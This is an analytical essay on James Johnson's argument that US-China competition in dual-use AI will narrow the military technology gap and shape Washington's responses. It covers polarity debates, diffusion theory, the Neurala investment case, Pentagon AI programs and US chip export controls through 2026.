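# James Johnson on the End of Military-Techno Pax Americana

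## Johnson's article and the concepts it uses

In *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?*, the strategic studies scholar James Johnson (2019) argued that competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies would probably narrow the technological gap between the two countries. He expected some smaller but technically advanced powers to gain ground too, though less. He also argued that the US government, which already saw China's work on AI as a threat to its lead, would probably treat even small Chinese advances as threats to national security.

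At the time, Johnson was a postdoctoral research fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California. He held a doctorate in politics and international relations from the University of Leicester, according to the speaker's biography *Dr. James Johnson*. He studied how emerging technology, especially AI, affects nuclear security and great-power rivalry.

Johnson asks whether the increasingly competitive relationship between the United States and China will dominate world politics and create a bipolar order, with two great powers, rather than a multipolar one, with several. He also asks why the United States sees China's progress in AI as a threat to its first-mover advantage, and how it might respond. The last two questions concern what people in Washington believe and do rather than the shape of the world, and the subtitle, "Washington's strategic responses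 to Chinese AI-enabled military technology", also emphasizes Washington. Johnson uses a broad notion of AI. His list of AI and "AI-enabling" technologies includes 5G mobile networks, robotics, quantum computing and big-data analytics, so Chinese progress in telephone networks is as relevant to his thesis as progress in automated targeting, which makes the thesis less precise than a claim about AI alone.

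Johnson's article went online in October 2019 and came out in print in 2021, in *The Pacific Review*, volume 34, issue 3, pages 351 to 378. Johnson returned to the subject in "New challenges to military-techno Pax Americana", the third chapter of *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021). *The US, Indo-Pacific, AI and Emerging Security Technologies*, Johnson's chapter in a 2022 Routledge handbook, reworks the argument again with a focus on the Indo-Pacific, and keeps much of the article's introduction almost word for word. Johnson's article in *The Washington Quarterly*, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), is a separate work on AI and nuclear war.

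### Pax Americana and its military technology

Pax Americana (Latin for "American peace", modeled on Pax Romana) refers to the relative peace and international order since 1945 that people who use the term attribute to American predominance. The historian Daniel Sargent (2018), in *Pax Americana*, defines it more strictly as a hierarchy among states in which the United States has responsibilities for order that no other state has. The United States competes for resources and influence, much as any country does, but it also aspires to set the rules of that competition. Much of its authority comes from the military security it provides to others. American presidents have not liked the term, and Kennedy in 1963, Nixon in 1970 and George H. W. Bush in 1991 each used it only to deny that they wanted such a thing.

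An order of this kind depends on the ability to fight far from home, which in turn depends on technology. The political scientist Barry Posen (2003), in *Command of the Commons*, traced American hegemony to command of the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. By command he meant that the United States gets vastly more military use out of these areas than anyone else, can credibly threaten to keep others out of them, and would win a fight over them. It could therefore go to war at short notice in places where it had few permanent forces. The equipment needed is very expensive and depends on a huge scientific and industrial base. In 2001 the Pentagon budgeted nearly as much for military research and development as Germany and France together budgeted for their entire armed forces. Posen concluded that a state wanting to challenge this command faced very high barriers to entry. He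 thought the American advantage did not extend to "contested zones", where weaker opponents could still fight American forces with some hope of success.

The 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, is the familiar showcase for American military technology. American forces used the F-117, a stealth aircraft that is hard to detect by radar, along with Tomahawk cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs. The Pentagon and its contractors afterwards spoke of one bomb for one target. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checked such claims against the data. Its report *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) confirms that air power achieved many of its objectives, but rates many of the postwar claims for these weapons as overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. GAO calculated that coalition aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided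 munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones for each target they destroyed. Cloud, smoke, dust and humidity made sensors less effective or unusable. An earlier report, *Operation Desert Storm Air War* (1996), credits the campaign's success to a mix of aircraft, from the old B-52 bomber to the F-117.

The case supports the link between technology and predominance, but less clearly than is commonly believed. Precision and stealth helped win the war, but people came to believe they had done more than the records support, and that belief can shape policy whether or not it is accurate. A similar gap between what a capability can do and what people believe it can do recurs throughout Johnson's article.

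### Polarity, first movers and diffusion

Polarity is the number of great powers that hold most of the power in the international system. Brooks and Wohlforth (2015), two political scientists at Dartmouth College, distinguish three kinds of system in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century*. In a unipolar system one state is more powerful than all others, in a bipolar system two roughly comparable states are well above the rest, and in a multipolar system three or more states share the top rank. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, the Cold War was bipolar, and the years after the Soviet collapse of 1991 are the standard example of unipolarity.

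Johnson uses "polarity" more loosely, to mean "the nature and distribution of power within the international system", and calls it a lens. The term has a narrower meaning in realism, the school of thought that explains world politics by how power is distributed among states. Blagden (2019), in *Power, Polarity, and Prudence*, a study of how British policymakers talk about multipolarity, stresses that realists treat polarity as a specific causal concept, in which the number of major powers is supposed to explain how states behave. Power can spread a long way before that number changes, so saying only that power is spreading is not yet a claim about polarity in the realist sense.

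A first-mover advantage is the lasting benefit a state gains by developing or fielding a technology before its rivals. The US Navy, for example, commissioned the first nuclear-powered submarine in 1954. Nearly half a century later, Posen counted only four other countries able to build nuclear attack submarines, and he thought China "scarcely able". This is partly because each boat costs more than a billion dollars, and partly because designing such weapons draws on decades of trial and error, experience that stays within the organizations that did the work.

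Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A 5G network, for example, can carry video to phones as well as data between sensors, drones and commanders, which is why Johnson lists 5G among the technologies that could change warfare. A nuclear attack submarine is not dual-use because it has no civilian market.

Diffusion means the spread of a technology, and of the ability to use it, from its first developers to others. An army can buy a machine in a year but take ten years to work out how to use it, and Johnson expects organization, doctrine and strategic culture to affect how well armed forces absorb AI. Diffusion gradually reduced the leverage that nineteenth-century Britain gained from commanding the sea, as the continental powers industrialized and coastal weapons such as the torpedo and the mine developed.

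Firms that develop a technology for profit want to sell it widely, and their rivals copy it, so a dual-use technology should diffuse faster than a purely military one and give the first mover a shorter lead. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which Johnson cites, applies this reasoning to AI. Horowitz compares AI more to electricity or the combustion engine than to any particular weapon, and he suggests that commercial development could spread its military uses quickly and so limit first-mover advantages. He presents this as a possibility, alongside an alternative.

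### The dispute about American decline

Johnson writes that since the end of the Cold War, American policymakers and analysts have worried about how long unipolarity would last and whether hegemony was worth pursuing at all. He relies on the political scientist Christopher Layne for the point that every administration from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama tried to preserve the American position.

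Layne had made the case for American decline in a 2012 article, "This Time It's Real". The title alludes to scholars who predicted decline in the 1980s, only for the Soviet Union to fall instead. Layne thought the financial crisis and recession that began in 2007 had proved them right after all. The crisis drew attention to the movement of wealth and power from West to East, mainly to China's benefit, and raised doubts about whether the United States could keep paying for its role. He concluded that the system was no longer unipolar and that the Pax Americana was winding down. He also rejected the idea that the institutions America had built after 1945 could preserve the order once the power behind them had gone. Writing again after Donald Trump's election, Layne called Trump a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause, and pointed to stagnant incomes, lost manufacturing jobs and slow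 productivity growth at home. In the same period, Sargent told an audience of historians that the collapse of the American world order might now pass for "simple fact".

Brooks and Wohlforth defended the opposite view. They accepted that China's rise was real and had put it in a class of its own, above Germany, Japan and Russia. But they thought it was nowhere near a peer of the United States, which would long remain the only superpower. They gave three reasons why comparisons with earlier rising powers mislead:

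- China stood at a much lower technological level than the leading state, which had not been true of past challengers.
- The American military lead was much larger than the leads that earlier challengers had to close.
- Turning economic capacity into military capacity had become far harder than it used to be.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how readily a country can turn wealth into military strength. Layne could be right about the movement of wealth and still be wrong about the balance of power if wealth no longer turns into military strength at anything like the old rate. AI could make the conversion that Brooks and Wohlforth thought so difficult easier, if a country can build useful military capability from commercial software, commercial chips and a large pool of civilian engineers. Johnson calls it an open question whether American advantages would be enough if China caught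 up in AI and turned its gains into military capability at lower cost and with less effort than the United States.

Brooks and Wohlforth, writing before Johnson, also raised a difficulty that bears on his method. They argued that polarity helps to explain why a world with one superpower differs from a world with two, but that it is "too blunt an instrument" for following the change from one to the other. Analysts who use it tend to say either that everything is changing or that nothing is, and to rely on measures that can serve for any century, such as economic size or military spending. In the 1980s such measures did not capture the growing weight and complexity of technology in military power, and so did not show that the Soviet Union was weakening. Johnson is studying this sort of change. He avoids the worst of the problem by looking at technologies directly instead of relying on an index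 of national power. But evidence that the gap is narrowing does not by itself show how many poles there will be, because polarity is a count and the narrowing is a matter of degree.

In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) conceded that the United States had become less dominant over twenty years but maintained that it was still safely on top. Joshua Shifrinson's reply, *The End of the American Era*, agrees that it is the most powerful country but denies that the distribution of power is unipolar. A good part of the disagreement is now about how far ahead the leading country must be for the system to count as unipolar.

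### Two claims under one title

Johnson argues that competition in dual-use AI will probably narrow the gap between the American and Chinese positions, and that Washington will probably look at any Chinese progress "through a military lens". The first claim is about capabilities and the second is about perception, and either could be true without the other. China could catch up without Washington noticing, or Washington could become alarmed even as China fell further behind. Something close to the latter happened in the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour although the United States was ahead.

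The two claims also need different evidence. Fielded weapons, exercises and combat are evidence about capabilities, while strategy papers, speeches and export rules are evidence about perception. For example, a new American restriction on chip sales to China would be good evidence that Washington is alarmed but poor evidence that the gap has narrowed. The claims can interact, since an alarmed government may take measures that slow its rival down or spur it on, which is a reason to weigh the evidence for each separately.

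Johnson writes of a perception in the United States that China's pursuit of AI will threaten America's "unassailable first-mover advantage". The phrase makes more sense as a description of what Americans believed, that their lead had been secure and no longer was, than as Johnson's own assessment of the lead, because an advantage that someone can threaten is not unassailable. Johnson is more careful in the handbook chapter, which says that China's pursuit of AI will feed a certain view in Washington of Beijing's intentions, "accurate or otherwise".

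The main clause of the article's title ends with a question mark, and the thesis does not amount to a yes, because a gap can narrow for a long time without closing. The corresponding chapter in Johnson's 2021 book has "new challenges" in its title where the article has "the end". It is also unclear what would count as an end. According to Sargent, the Pax Americana existed alongside a separate Soviet-led order throughout the Cold War and became nearly global only after 1991. A bipolar order with China could therefore take away that near-global reach and still leave an American-led order among the allies of the United States.

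## Whether AI narrows the military gap, and how many great powers result

Johnson never sets out his forecast as a formal argument. Johnson's 2019 introduction gives the conclusion, a narrower technological gap between the great powers, and most of the reasoning appears in the 2022 handbook chapter. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is a dual-use technology, and commercial demand drives much of its development.
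2. Technology of this kind diffuses faster than technology that armed forces develop for themselves.
3. Therefore the gap between the United States and China narrows, and other technically advanced states gain some ground too.
4. Therefore the distribution of power in the international system changes.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is dual-use. But to show that the military gap narrows, the argument also needs a premise that armed forces can turn commercial AI into military strength, and the list doesn't include one. Johnson is aware of the difficulty and warns that China's commercial lead in adopting new technologies will not easily carry over into specialized military uses.

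Faster diffusion also does not guarantee a narrower gap. Suppose the leader's systems double in performance every year and a rival copies each advance two years late. The rival then always has a quarter of the leader's performance. If it learns to copy in one year, it has half. But if the leader's progress also speeds up to fourfold a year, the rival is back at a quarter, even though it copies twice as fast. Diffusion narrows the gap only if the delay in copying falls by a larger factor than the leader's pace rises.

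### When a first mover keeps its lead

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz makes the fullest case that commercial technology diffuses faster. In his theory, the speed at which an innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force has to reorganize to use it. Railroads let nineteenth-century armies move and mass troops much faster. Merchants also wanted fast shipping, so dense rail networks went up in many countries, and armies struggled to keep an advantage for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have no civilian buyers and are expensive and very complex, so few states can copy them.

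Training an advanced AI model takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less. A country that could not have trained the model may therefore still be able to use it, especially if the developer gives it away. Many developers share their work. In 2015, for example, Google opened TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems, to the public.

Other military uses of AI have no obvious civilian counterpart. Horowitz's example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, which a rival would have to steal or reinvent. If companies in most countries remain unable to afford the necessary computing, he expects AI to spread mainly through trade, agreements between governments and espionage. First movers would then keep their lead for longer, and there would be upheaval among the leading powers but no general narrowing of the military gap. So Horowitz supports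 step 2 only for military uses that stay close to civilian ones, and in 2018 he thought it too early to know how many uses would do so.

Equal access to technology does not bring equal military strength either. Every country in Europe had railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. Horowitz later applied this point to the United States in a ChinaTalk podcast interview, *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He worried that American companies would lead the world in AI while their government was slow to adopt it, and that China might develop the technology later but adopt it faster. If he is right, the military gap could narrow for reasons largely unrelated to how fast the technology spreads.

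### Johnson's three constraints

Johnson names three constraints on military AI, citing an article by Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne. The first is hardware, which covers both the processors and the work of integrating sophisticated software with them. This integration requires what he calls "internal correctness". The software has to be right in itself and fit the machine exactly, because it obeys no physical law that an engineer can observe from outside, the way one can observe air flowing over a wing. The second constraint is the complexity of machine-learning algorithms, and the third is the resources and know-how needed to deploy the code effectively.

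Johnson first describes these constraints as slowing smaller powers, namely Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. In his conclusion, he says they slow the building of AI into weapons in general, and could therefore concentrate leadership in the United States, China and, to a lesser degree, Russia.

A difficulty that every state faces favors the largest ones, probably because much of the cost is fixed. A team of specialists or a test range costs about the same whether it serves ten weapons or ten thousand, so a country with a large arsenal pays less per weapon. Singapore's national AI program, by comparison, was commercially driven and worth US$110 million. South Korea had built a semi-autonomous gun, the SGR-A1, to guard its border with the North, but in Johnson's account it still lagged in AI, largely for lack of investment.

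These constraints give reason to expect few leaders, but not specifically two. A shortage of advanced processors could hold back China as well as Singapore, and Johnson notes that China was short of experienced engineers and top researchers. If China cannot overcome these constraints, they will widen the gap he expects to narrow.

Image recognition for tasks like tagging photos spreads much as described in steps 1 and 2. If a company trains a model to tag vacation photos, a developer in Singapore can download a similar one, adjust it with a few thousand pictures of her own and run it on rented computers. Mistakes do little harm. Armed forces can benefit almost as directly. Horowitz points out that the Pentagon's Project Maven, which automates the analysis of drone video, involves the same basic task as tagging photos.

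If a government wants to put the model in a missile that has to find and hit one type of vehicle, vacation photos are poor training material. The missile's infrared sensor views vehicles from above, perhaps through smoke, while their owners try to hide them. The model must run on a processor small enough to fit in the missile, because the enemy will try to jam any connection to a distant data center. Engineers have to satisfy themselves that it will not mistake a bus for a rocket launcher in conditions they never tested, which is hard when the model learned from examples rather than from rules someone wrote. Horowitz adds that the military version needs extra protection against hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). Someone must also collect the target images, run the trials and train the crews. The United States and China can afford to do this for many kinds of weapon, while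 Singapore could perhaps do it for one or two.

### The complexity of modern weapons

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, make the most detailed case against the idea that diffusion narrows the military gap. They argue that a latecomer gains from copying only if it can start production without too much difficulty and if the necessary knowledge spreads. Both conditions held around 1900, but Gilli and Gilli think the growing complexity of weapons has since made both harder to meet.

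A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two parts can interfere with each other, 300 parts make about 45,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Much of the knowledge needed to deal with such problems is tacit, meaning people learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States discovered this when it tried to remake Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads. Few records survived from the 1980s, nearly all the experts had left, and the work took ten years and cost more than $90 million. A foreign country working from stolen blueprints would have even more difficulty.

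Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Imperial Germany matched Britain's revolutionary battleship, the Dreadnought, within three to five years. China had advantages that Germany lacked, including large foreign investment and cyber espionage, yet Gilli and Gilli judged its stealth fighter still inferior to the American F-22 about twenty years after the program began. They also argue that a strong civilian industry helps less than it once did. Car manufacturers could move into aircraft and tanks during the First World War, but a modern civilian firm's laboratories, skills and machine tools are of little use for making a stealth aircraft. If that holds for AI-enabled weapons too, the commercial origins of AI matter much less than Johnson supposes.

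Horowitz replies that stealth is an outlier, uniquely hard to copy by the standards of the past few hundred years, so a country could fail at stealth and still catch up in much else. An article in The Asan Forum accepts that a solid commercial base is not enough, but argues that military and civilian technology have common roots. It cites Aegis, the US Navy's missile-defense system, which relies on dual-use technology for more than 75 percent of its components. This example seems to support Gilli and Gilli at least as much. The navy fielded Aegis in 1983 and the system reportedly remained unrivaled decades later, which suggests that the components were not what made it hard to copy.

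Gilli and Gilli are less convincing about AI itself. They thought it could complement the creativity and intuition of weapons designers but not replace them. They wrote this before AI systems could produce large amounts of working software, and they attribute most of the delays in advanced weapons to software. Cheaper software engineering would lower one of the barriers they describe, though the country with the best AI might gain the most.

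A challenger may not need to copy the leader's weapons. Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, raised this objection with the two researchers, noting that a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while a new American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli answered that the United States can also make cheap moves that force expensive responses, and that China would hardly be building carriers, fighters and attack submarines if it thought missiles were enough. This is a good answer about China's ambitions, but it is less convincing about the seas near China, where missiles that kept American carriers at a distance would shift the balance even if China had copied nothing.

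In the same interview he remarked that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". The war in Ukraine revived it. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* puts the hit rate of Ukraine's low-cost precision systems above 80 percent. Human pilots steer many of these drones, so the figure is better evidence of cheap precision than of AI, but a middle-sized country evidently did not have to master 300,000 components to achieve that precision. In a brief for the NATO Defense College, Gilli and Gilli put their claim more carefully and stress ships and aircraft that must operate against capable opponents. That version is much easier to defend, because cheap AI-enabled weapons may spread widely even if the ability to build a good submarine does not.

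### How long a general-purpose technology takes

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI with electricity and reach a conclusion that poses a problem for steps 2 and 3. They classify both as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and produce their benefits mainly through changes in the technologies around them. "Dual-use" is a weaker description, since it also fits aircraft engines, which have civilian and military buyers but a narrow range of uses.

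According to Ding and Dafoe, general-purpose technologies affect military power through many applications rather than one decisive weapon, and indirectly by making the whole economy more productive. The largest effects come late. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which meant changing how the whole factory distributed power. Industry first used dynamos in the 1870s, but manufacturing productivity did not reflect the full benefit until the 1920s.

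Ding and Dafoe also propose that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology, which they call the industrial dependency hypothesis. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in its war with Japan in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to exploit electrification as Britain did. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Ding and Dafoe argue that an army has not electrified just because it has acquired a single dynamo. They object to Horowitz's leveling scenario on this ground, though they acknowledge that it is only one of the scenarios he considers. Much the same is true of an army that has only downloaded an AI model.

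The hypothesis weakens Johnson's argument about smaller states, which may have good programmers but no large AI industry. It doesn't obviously weaken his argument about China, which has a large AI industry, though Ding and Dafoe think their theory counts against the idea that AI will let rising powers leapfrog the United States.

Their estimate of the timing is open to doubt, because one historical case is not enough to establish how long AI will take to spread. Electrification required generators, cables and rebuilt factories, whereas much AI software runs on computers and networks that armies already own, so it could spread in years rather than decades. But armed forces still have to buy equipment, retrain people and rewrite doctrine, and none of that has become noticeably quicker.

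### Two great powers or several

In the handbook chapter, Johnson writes that a shift to bipolarity between the United States and China is more likely than multipolarity "in the short-to-medium term". He also writes that AI competition is more multipolar than the US-Soviet contest was. He expects commercial diffusion to accompany, and perhaps even accelerate, a "shift toward multipolarity".

The obvious way to reconcile these statements is to read them as describing different periods. In the near term, the three constraints limit military AI to a few states, producing a bipolar order. Over time, commercial AI spreads and helps technically advanced small and middle powers rise. Johnson's wording supports this reading, since he ties the constraints to the near term and the rise of the middle powers to the longer term.

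It does not remove the whole difficulty. Johnson says the competition already has multipolar features, so he is not describing only a later stage. The constraints would also have to loosen, and he does not explain why they should. Cheaper computing would loosen them, but if the cost of the most capable systems keeps rising, middle powers may fall further behind even as older models become free. He names South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand as likely pioneers, yet he also lists all four among the states that the constraints will hold back. He gives no dates for "short-to-medium term", so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the forecast.

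Johnson's claims are easier to reconcile if he is counting different things. Many states and companies can take part in developing AI, while only two states have the means to act as great powers. Singapore, for example, might lead the world in some branch of AI and help write its technical standards, but nobody would call it a great power. On this reading, bipolar power is compatible with widely shared innovation. But Johnson then loses his grounds for expecting a multipolar order, because succeeding in technology would not make middle powers great powers.

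His question also leaves out an answer. He asks whether the order will be bipolar or multipolar, and it may simply remain unipolar.

### Whether technological leads measure polarity

The system is still unipolar if the test is Posen's command of the commons, meaning the sea, space and high-altitude air. The United States has more aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines than China and a worldwide network of bases, while China's navy operates mostly in its own region. Geography widens this gap, since China has wary neighbors on several sides while the United States has oceans. The United States is therefore still the only great power if a great power must be able to project force around the world. This objection to step 4 holds even if AI has considerably narrowed the technological gap.

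The Norwegian scholar Øystein Tunsjø argued in 2018 that the system had already become bipolar, because the United States and China were both far ahead of any third state. He pointed out that scholars had counted the Soviet Union as a pole even though it never equaled the United States either. In his view, the gap between first and second place, which Johnson writes about, matters less than the gap between second and third. A critic could answer that the Soviet Union had armies in the middle of Europe and threatened American interests in several regions at once, which China does not do to the same extent. More information about AI would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to count great powers.

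The political scientist William Thompson defines a system as unipolar if one state holds more than half of the available power, and bipolar if two states together hold at least half, with at least a quarter each. If the American share fell from 60 to 52 percent while China's rose from 15 to 24, the gap would shrink from 45 points to 28, but the system would still be unipolar. A much smaller further shift, to 49 and 26 percent, would make it bipolar. Thompson's index also relies on energy consumption and on weapons such as carriers, submarines and bombers, so it would measure improvements in military software poorly or not at all.

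A technological lead is part of what realists call latent power, the wealth, skill and industry from which a state can build armed forces. Latent power and polarity often diverge. In 1937 the United States had about 35 percent of the world's manufacturing, against 14 percent for the Soviet Union and 11 percent for Germany, yet scholars usually describe the system then as multipolar. After 1945 the Soviet Union was far poorer than the United States, but its army made it one of two poles. Its economic and technological weakness undermined that position only after decades. A lead in AI is therefore better evidence of what the distribution of power may become than of what it is now.

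AI could weaken American command of the commons, which depends on relatively few expensive ships, submarines, aircraft and satellites. Horowitz suggests that swarms of cheap, networked weapons might make these platforms vulnerable. The United States could then lose much of its command without China or anyone else acquiring it, so the American advantage would shrink but no new great power would emerge.

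## How Washington sees Chinese AI and how it has responded

Johnson's forecast about Washington depends on a chain of actions and reactions. A Chinese company makes progress in a dual-use field such as image recognition. American officials cannot rule out that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, will benefit, so they treat the progress as military. They cut off China's access to American technology, increase US spending on technology, or do both. Beijing concludes that the United States means to hold China back, so it invests more in AI and in becoming independent of American suppliers. This leads to further Chinese progress, which again worries Washington.

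Johnson calls this kind of action and reaction a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt countermeasures. Dual-use technology makes the dilemma worse because the United States can use satellites to count warships, but not to find out whether a company that sells face recognition to shopping malls also supplies the PLA. China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which its civilian economy and military share technology, people and resources, gives Americans a reason to suspect all such companies.

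The idea fits best when both states mainly want to be safe. If one wants to overturn the existing order, its rival's alarm is justified, and the rival's restraint will do little to ease tensions. Johnson does not settle which case applies here. He allows that Washington may be misreading Beijing, but he also counts China among the "revisionist and dissatisfied powers", meaning those that want to change the order.

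### The Neurala investment

Johnson's example is Neurala, a Boston start-up whose software helps drones and robots recognize objects and avoid obstacles. He writes that Haiyin Capital, a Chinese state-run company, "outmaneuvered" the US Air Force's efforts to acquire the software in 2017. His source, Perlez and Mozur's New York Times story *China Bets On Sensitive U.S. Start-Ups, Worrying The Pentagon* (2017), gives a less dramatic account.

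Neurala had shown its software to the secretary of the Air Force, using a small robot from Best Buy that recognized her and followed her around during a meeting. According to Max Versace, Neurala's chief executive, she told him the technology was awesome and should go everywhere, and then "no one followed up". Neurala needed money, and as part of a $1.2 million funding round it took some from Haiyin, an investment firm backed by a state-run group, Everbright. Haiyin got a minority stake, and Versace said Neurala made sure Haiyin had no access to the source code. The date is also wrong, since Ray (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, puts the investment in June 2016.

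The Air Force had paid Neurala for earlier research but did not follow up, so it did not lose a contest for the software.

The case still shows how Washington came to see such deals. Ray, an analyst at a defense research firm, told the commission, which advises Congress, that the PLA might benefit if the investor gained access to Neurala's code. He also feared that Chinese money might keep American agencies from using the software, wasting what they had already spent on it. The Air Force could lose the software because American officials were nervous, even if nobody in China saw the code.

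They had some reason to be, because Haiyin's founder had said in a Chinese interview that he wanted to move part of the research and development to China. But the example covers only the middle of Johnson's chain. It begins with Chinese money rather than a Chinese advance, and it includes no reaction from Beijing.

The Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), was already studying deals of this kind. In the published version of its study, *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, Brown and Singh (2018) calculated that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of all American venture deals between 2015 and 2017. This figure counts deals rather than dollars, so a deal counts the same whether Chinese investors supplied a few thousand dollars or all the money. Their stronger point was that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which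 screens foreign purchases for security risks, could review only deals that gave the foreign investor control. This meant it could not review a minority stake like Haiyin's.

Officials circulated the study internally in early 2017, and MacroPolo (2018) found that it was influencing policy long before its release in March 2018. Senator John Cornyn, who had singled out AI for extra scrutiny, introduced a bill to widen the committee's powers. Tucker (2017) reported that former defense and White House officials doubted that keeping Chinese investors out of start-ups was the best method, and some thought the government should simply try to outspend China. Congress passed the bill in 2018, and the committee can now review some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology.

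### Programs with little money

The Pentagon also had programs to keep its own forces ahead, the broadest of which was the Third Offset, announced in 2014. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's other strengths. Brown and Singh describe the first as nuclear weapons and the second as the electronics behind stealth, night vision and laser-guided bombs. The third relied on autonomy and on people working closely with machines. Much of its technology came from commercial start-ups, which is why Chinese investment in them caused such concern.

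Project Maven, the drone-video program, followed in 2017. In 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to speed the adoption of AI across the armed forces, and its research agency DARPA began the AI Next program. In its first AI strategy, released in February 2019, the Defense Department warned that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. Johnson notes that the department gave few details of how it would carry out or fund the strategy.

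Johnson was blunter in *Is the US losing the artificial intelligence arms race?*, a piece for general readers that The Conversation published in October 2019, the same month his article appeared. He wrote that the Pentagon's actions had been "largely bureaucratic, rather than concrete" and that the Third Offset, Maven and AI Next had "minimal funding". "Minimal" seems too harsh for AI Next, for which DARPA had announced more than $2 billion, though over several years and partly for existing programs.

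This verdict is awkward for Johnson's argument, because if Washington treats even small Chinese advances as threats to national security, one would expect it to spend accordingly. One explanation is that restrictions are easier, because the government can ban a sale without asking Congress for money, while a new weapon has to get through a procurement system that Johnson describes as slow and badly coordinated. The companies also have to cooperate, and in 2018 Google decided to leave Maven after its employees protested. Another possible explanation is that officials were less alarmed than they sounded. A department that warns about China also has a budget to defend, so its strategy papers are weaker evidence of what it believes than measures it has to spend money on.

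American suppliers lost a large customer when Washington restricted Huawei, the Chinese maker of 5G equipment. Johnson calls the measures against Huawei and Chinese chipmakers "draconian" and thinks they could speed up the decoupling of the United States and China.

He also reports further measures that American analysts and policymakers had proposed:

- The Pentagon should run war games and similar exercises on disruptive uses of AI.
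- The government should draw on think tanks, academics and engineers to work out a strategy.
- Military research should give priority to autonomy and robotics, as cheap ways to make a force more effective.
- Research agencies should seek more money for AI and support university programs, so that the country keeps its lead in talent.
- The Pentagon should fund fail-safe technology for military AI.

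None of these proposals involves denying anything to China. The most consequential measures since then have been export controls, which do little else.

### Speed and safety

Johnson sees a possible advantage in the slower American approach. Industry experts have warned that China's aggressive and centralized program could produce badly conceived systems that make advanced weapons less reliable. He argues that if the United States takes its time, it may fall behind in quantity for a while but end up with safer and more capable tools. He adds that this restraint could come under intense pressure if Washington sees Chinese progress as an imminent threat to its lead.

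The argument holds only if the Americans use the extra time for testing. Johnson blames much of the delay on procurement rules, thin funding and offices that do not work together. Delays of that kind, such as a three-year wait for a contract, do not make a system safer.

The condition he attached has held up better. In January 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) issued a new AI strategy. Secretary Pete Hegseth treated military AI as a race in it, and argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. He also wanted contracts to let the department use commercial models for any lawful purpose.

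Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary could exploit. Anthropic challenged this in court.

The strategy fits Johnson's prediction well, since a sense of rivalry outweighed caution. The dispute fits less well because it was mainly about whether the government or its supplier decides how the military may use a model. That question would have come up even if China had no AI.

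### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced semiconductors, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two months later the Commerce Department blacklisted 36 more companies and organizations, including China's top maker of memory chips. The head of its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, said the aim was to keep China from using "powerful, commercially available technologies for military modernization" and human rights abuses, according to the same firm's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*. This is very nearly what Johnson predicted, since the technology was commercial and the official reason for withholding it was largely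 military.

Policy became erratic in 2025. In April the Trump administration halted exports to China of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to stay within the American limits, and three months later it reversed itself (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026 (BIS, 2026). It would now decide license applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, provided that the chips stayed below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Sellers also had to meet conditions, including independent testing in the United States.

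Selling powerful AI chips to China is hard to reconcile with the belief that any Chinese progress is a threat. BIS still used the language of security, justifying the rule by the need to maintain American technological superiority. Its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a BIS press release (2026) that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, presumably by earning money for American companies and keeping Chinese developers using American products.

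If officials can cite national security both when they ban a chip and when they allow its sale, we can't predict much about their next decision from how they see Chinese progress. This weakens one possible defense of Johnson, that he predicted how Washington would see that progress rather than what it would do about it. Money and lobbying may be better predictors of what Washington does.

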